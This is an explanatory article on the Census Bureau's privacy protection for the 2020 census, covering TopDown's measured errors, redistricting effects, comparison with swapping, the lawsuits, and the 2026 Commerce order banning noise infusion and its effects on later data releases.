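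VaultGemma's ε of 2 applies to each sequence of text separately, while the census guarantee covers a person's whole record, and each person should appear in the census only once. An ε of 2 therefore doesn't mean that VaultGemma protects people better than the census does.

The census figure also excludes the totals that the Bureau kept exact, and it applies only to the redistricting file. The Bureau later published other tables from the same answers, and these add to each person's privacy loss.

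Ruggles is right that an ε of 19.61 guarantees very little on its own. But the Bureau spread this privacy budget over so many counts that each still got a lot of noise. In the simulated attack on the 2010 census, the system built for 2020 protected most of the people whom swapping had exposed. As with many private language models, the evidence that it works comes more from tests than from the formal limit.

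### Errors in small and large places

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, measured TopDown's errors using two versions of the 2010 census that the Bureau had made with the program's final settings. Swapping had left the number of people in each block unchanged, so they could compare TopDown's population totals directly with the Bureau's original count. The average error for a block was 4.9 people, about a fifth of the population of the median inhabited block, which had 23 residents.

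Swapping had changed the published counts by race, so the researchers had to measure those errors indirectly. They used the noisy counts from before the adjustment, which the Bureau released in 2023. Each noisy count *N* is the true count plus noise with a known variance σ². If *Y* is the adjusted count from a separate run of the program, its mean squared error is

$$\text{average of } (Y - N)^2 - \sigma^2$$

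As an invented example, if the average squared difference were 1,609 and the noise had a variance of 1,600, the remainder would be 9, and its square root would give a typical error of three people. Kenny and colleagues found an error of about that size for racial groups in census blocks. Such an error can be larger than a small group itself.

The errors from noise hardly grow with an area's population. Five extra people is a serious error in a block of 23, but only about 0.1% of a tract with 4,000 residents. Ordinary census mistakes, such as missing people or counting them twice, do grow with population. Earlier Bureau research estimated that they averaged 0.4 people in blocks with fewer than ten residents and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. Noise is therefore the main problem in very small places, while counting mistakes matter more in large ones.

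Across all blocks, the Bureau estimated an average error of 5.5 people from missed or wrongly included residents and 1.5 from other mistakes, such as placing a home in the wrong block. Kenny and colleagues squared and added the errors to estimate how much TopDown increased the variance of block counts:

$$\frac{1.5^2 + 5.5^2 + 4.9^2}{1.5^2 + 5.5^2} = \frac{56.5}{32.5} \approx 1.74$$

By this rough calculation, the privacy protection increased the variance by about three-quarters.

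### How much error came from the adjustment

The adjustment removed far more error than it added. Before the adjustment, block counts were off by an average of 39.1 people, more than the population of a typical block. The counts of Hispanic and multiracial people were especially noisy because they are sums of many smaller counts, each with its own noise.

However, the noise averages zero, so any consistent overcount or undercount must come from the adjustment. TopDown gave small blocks, block groups and voting districts about two or three people too many on average and took people from large ones. To see how much of the error was systematic, Kenny and colleagues compared the two runs. If the errors were pure chance, those in one run would tell us nothing about those in the other, and the correlation would be zero:

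| Area | Median population | Correlation between the errors in total population |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 23 | 0.449 |
| Block group | 1,242 | 0.619 |
| Voting district | 1,215 | 0.600 |
| Tract | 4,014 | −0.007 |
| Town or other place | 1,068 | 0.572 |

Tract counts are fairly accurate because TopDown measures tracts directly. Voting districts often don't match its geographic levels, so users have to add up counts from smaller areas.

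For the voting-age population of towns and other places, the correlation was 0.63. Kenny and colleagues squared this number and concluded that about 40% of the variance was systematic. Their estimate is probably too low, because if each error is the sum of a part that recurs in every run and an independent random part, the correlation itself is the recurring share of the variance, 63%. Averaging several runs would not remove the recurring part.

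The adjustment also produced some absurd blocks. TopDown added noise to people and homes separately, so the 2020 tables include blocks with residents but no occupied homes. Others have children but no adults, which can happen if the program rounds a few adults down to zero but keeps the children.

In larger places, odd numbers are harder to interpret. A reader of the blog that published the objections by Dwork and others pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York where the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans. The reader suspected noise but acknowledged that data-entry errors, pranks or actual Native American residents could also explain the number.

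### Drawing voting districts

States have to draw voting districts with nearly equal populations. Cohen and colleagues report that more than half of the states keep their congressional districts within one person of each other, although no official rule requires it. After the 2010 census, each of Alabama's seven districts had either 682,819 or 682,820 residents according to the census count.

With TopDown, nobody outside the Bureau can tell whether districts match that closely. But the count was never accurate enough to justify such precision. The Bureau estimates that the 2020 census undercounted Black residents by 3.3% and Hispanic residents by 5%.

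In *Revised*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) published an updated analysis of how the new system would affect redistricting, using demonstration data from April 2021. The Bureau had produced these data by running a test version of TopDown on the 2010 census. They found that population differences between districts could be five or more times the nominal limit, so a plan that seemed to keep districts within 0.1% of each other might allow differences of 0.5%. They also found that errors were larger where people of different races lived together, and disproportionately affected minority groups and Democratic voters.

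In the final version, population counts were still too low for block groups, voting districts and towns where 30% to 70% of residents were not white, but only by one to three people on average.

Cohen and colleagues reached more reassuring conclusions from reconstructed records for Texas. They ran TopDown repeatedly with different privacy budgets and drew thousands of districts in Dallas County. With an ε of 1 for all levels below the nation, the population count for a district of about 13,000 people was typically off by a few hundred at most. Districts made from whole tracts usually had smaller errors, because errors inside a tract cancelled out.

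They also tested whether noise would hide racially polarized voting, which minority voters must show in many Voting Rights Act cases. Experts estimate it by comparing each precinct's racial make-up with its election results. The noise seemed to weaken the pattern considerably under the usual method, which gives a precinct with ten voters as much weight as one with a thousand. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers weighted precincts by votes or left out the smallest ones.

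### TopDown and swapping side by side

Swapping was clearly more accurate for total population, because it left every block's total exact. For race and ethnicity, Kenny and colleagues found errors of similar size under both methods.

The Bureau keeps the details of its swapping secret, so in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the method from public documents, court papers and conversations with employees. They applied their version to artificial household records that matched the 2010 tables. They considered a swap rate of 2% to 10% of households realistic for the Bureau.

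In Alabama's counties, swapping caused larger errors in the race counts than ToyDown did. But at block level, realistic swapping rates produced less random variation than TopDown. The researchers point out that this probably also means less privacy. Both methods caused large errors in rural areas.

Noise tends to make racially polarized voting look weaker, while swapping biased the estimates upward. Swapping also made tracts look more racially mixed on average, even though it mainly moves households that stand out from their neighbours. Many of those households stand out because of their size rather than their race, and both households in a swap can make the tract they move to more mixed.

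These results depend on how closely the rebuilt method resembles the real one, but they show that researchers can't assume an error in the 2020 data continues one from 2010.

### What the demonstration data changed

The Bureau published five sets of demonstration data before it chose the final settings. The first came out in October 2019, three followed in 2020 and the last appeared in April 2021, according to a press release from the Census Bureau (2021). The budget grew more than fourfold:

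| Version | ε for people | ε for homes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sets | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The figures for the demonstration data come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The Bureau chose the April settings after more than 600 test runs. It had always expected the final ε to be much higher than in the early demonstration sets, so not all of the increase was a concession to critics.

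The Bureau did make some changes in direct response to complaints. After users found that the April data had become less accurate for tribal areas, it reorganized TopDown's hierarchy to treat those areas separately. It used most of the additional budget for total population and for race and ethnicity in block groups and larger areas. It also changed the adjustment to reduce the errors in racially diverse places. Kenny and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from the bigger budget and how much from the better program, but they praise the rounds of testing and revision as exemplary.

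Tribal governments didn't get everything they asked for. The National Congress of American Indians wanted the Bureau to keep the state-level figures for tribal areas exact, as it did for state populations, but the Bureau refused (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*). The Bureau did give more of the privacy budget to towns and townships, which also cut across TopDown's hierarchy, after local users asked for more accuracy there. Many places depend on the figures for their share of federal money, so even a small error can cost them funding.

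### The lawsuits

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy on the redistricting data, arguing that it would make the numbers inaccurate. The first version of the redistricting analysis by Kenny and colleagues became part of the case. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan's Supplemental Report* (2021), government lawyers cited two critiques of the analysis. One was a call for scepticism until the paper had passed peer review. In the other, computer scientists and privacy experts said the paper contained a "common but serious mistake".

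That second critique concerned predictions of race. Kenny and colleagues had predicted voters' race from their surnames and census data for their neighbourhoods, about as accurately with TopDown as with swapping. Their critics replied that this was ordinary statistical inference. Kenny and colleagues later agreed that it doesn't violate differential privacy, but maintained that the public may care more about whether a stranger can guess their race than about how.

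The judges declined to block the method, and the Bureau released the redistricting data in August 2021. In 2025, America First Legal, a conservative legal group, brought another suit over differential privacy in the 2020 census and later refiled it.

### Two ideas of the true numbers

In *Differential Perspectives* (2026, first published in 2022), Boyd and Sarathy argue that the two sides were often talking past each other. They conducted more than 40 interviews to compare the views of the people involved. Many data users treated the published 2010 tables as the truth, so they saw any departure from them as damage. The Bureau used its confidential file as the standard. Swapping had already made the published tables differ from that file, and neither was a perfect count of the population.

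In *Comment*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023) reply that they were comparing an old policy with a new one, which doesn't require perfect data. Courts and mapmakers use the published counts as they are, errors included. The researchers also point out that swapping didn't affect block totals, so the 2010 totals matched the Bureau's file. This is a good answer on the size of districts, but it is less convincing for counts by race, where the 2010 tables had errors that nobody outside the Bureau could measure.

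The Bureau itself contributed to the confusion. In July 2018, it asked data users what they needed without telling them that it planned to replace its privacy method, as Bouk and boyd describe in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*. The Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, announced the plan on a government blog a month later.

Secrecy had also made swapping look better than it was. As far as Kenny and colleagues know, the Bureau never published a measure of swapping's errors for any census from 1990 to 2010. It could publish TopDown's code and settings because the protection doesn't depend on hiding them. Users could now see the error in the new tables but not the similar error in the old ones. Ballesteros and colleagues write that this forced users to confront the fiction that census data were "ground truth".

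The Bureau at first refused to release the noisy counts, which researchers needed to calculate margins of error. By the time it changed its mind, it had deleted the counts behind one set of demonstration data.

### What the 2026 order bans

On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce signed Department Administrative Order 216-26. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish as official statistics. It puts the available methods in order:

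1. The agencies should prefer coarsening.
2. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the purpose of a statistic.
3. They may not use noise infusion for any statistical product.

The order defines noise infusion as changing a dataset by adding random values to some of its entries. Swapping moves real records around, so it doesn't obviously fit this definition, but the Census Bureau counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*. The order therefore rules out a return to swapping, the method used in 2010, as well as differential privacy.

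The ban doesn't override any law, so Title 13 still forbids the Census Bureau from publishing figures that would identify someone's answers. If the Bureau can't make a table safe by coarsening or suppression, it can't publish that table.

The Bureau defends the order by saying that noise led people to consider its statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. It calls the policy a "positive shift" but acknowledges that the statistics may be less detailed as a result, especially for small areas and groups.

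The 2020 tables stay as they are. Employees and outside researchers can still use noise in working papers and articles that aren't official publications. The Bureau can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more noise.

### Would the ban make the data more accurate?

The order has a reasonable idea behind it. If a block has 23 residents, it is accurate to report between 20 and 29 but not to report 26. A reader who needs to know about that one block may well prefer the range.

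Noise gives more accurate totals than ranges when many blocks are added together. If the Bureau reports only that each of 100 blocks has between 20 and 29 residents, their total could be anywhere from 2,000 to 2,900. If it instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of five to each block, the total will usually be within 100 of the truth. The Bureau could publish totals for towns and counties separately, but people who draw voting districts need to combine blocks in ways nobody can predict.

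The order contains no measurements of error under any method. APDU, a data users' group, makes a similar objection in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), arguing that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. It adds that even critics of the 2020 system have deep concerns about the ban. Damien Desfontaines, who supports differential privacy, argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing useful tools doesn't remove the underlying trade-off.

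Coarsening can also erase small groups. If each of 1,000 blocks had three Asian residents and the Bureau rounded every count to the nearest ten, all 1,000 blocks would show none. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the Bureau may publish less information about race and ethnicity. APDU says officials are already using the order to justify removing some demographic information from the next census. Wang (2026) reported for NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the files for redistricting could shrink too.

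Dwork, Abowd and five other researchers object that the order could also weaken privacy. As the brewery example showed, several exact totals that look harmless can together reveal one firm's answer. The researchers also note that, besides swapping, the ban covers another form of noise that the Bureau has used in its quarterly workforce figures since 2002 and the differential privacy it has used in commuting data since 2008.

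The seven researchers attribute the order to politics. They cite a complaint by the Center for Renewing America, an organization founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director, that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' status even if the census asked about citizenship. The complaint is evidence of what some supporters of a ban wanted, but it doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted.

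Noise also protects only what the Bureau publishes. Officials who could see the confidential file could find out who is a citizen without the tables, and only the law prevents them from doing so. The more direct danger is that people outside the Bureau could work out some of the answers from detailed, exact tables.

Dwork pioneered differential privacy and Abowd led its adoption at the Bureau, so both have a stake in the matter. But their point about exact totals follows from arithmetic, and the order doesn't specify how the Bureau should deal with it.

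### Delayed surveys and the 2030 census

The order's first visible effect was a delay to results from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey on subjects such as income, health insurance and commuting. On 4 August 2026, the Bureau announced that it was indefinitely postponing the one-year estimates for 2025. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order for the delay in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce and asked the department to help resolve the problem.

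The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October. They were the first data from the survey under the new policy, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026). But one-year estimates are a poor test of the ban's effect on small places, because the main tables include only areas with at least 65,000 people (Census Bureau, 2026). A supplementary set covers areas with at least 20,000.

Smaller towns and neighbourhoods depend on estimates that combine five years of answers. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the estimates for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027. They may not show the full effect either, because the Bureau is changing the survey's methods gradually and expects to finish by 2029.

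The ban hardly affects most of the Bureau's economic indicators, because suppression already protects them. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression, but the Bureau is still looking for a way to protect County Business Patterns, its local figures on firms and their employees. Some employment data will keep their noise for now, because the states that supply the records require it in their agreements with the Bureau.

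The Bureau considers the census the hardest data to protect because of its size and detail. It hasn't yet chosen a method for 2030, and plans to publish a demonstration product for public comment in mid-2027. Users will then be able to compare coarsened census tables with the noisy ones from 2020 for the first time.
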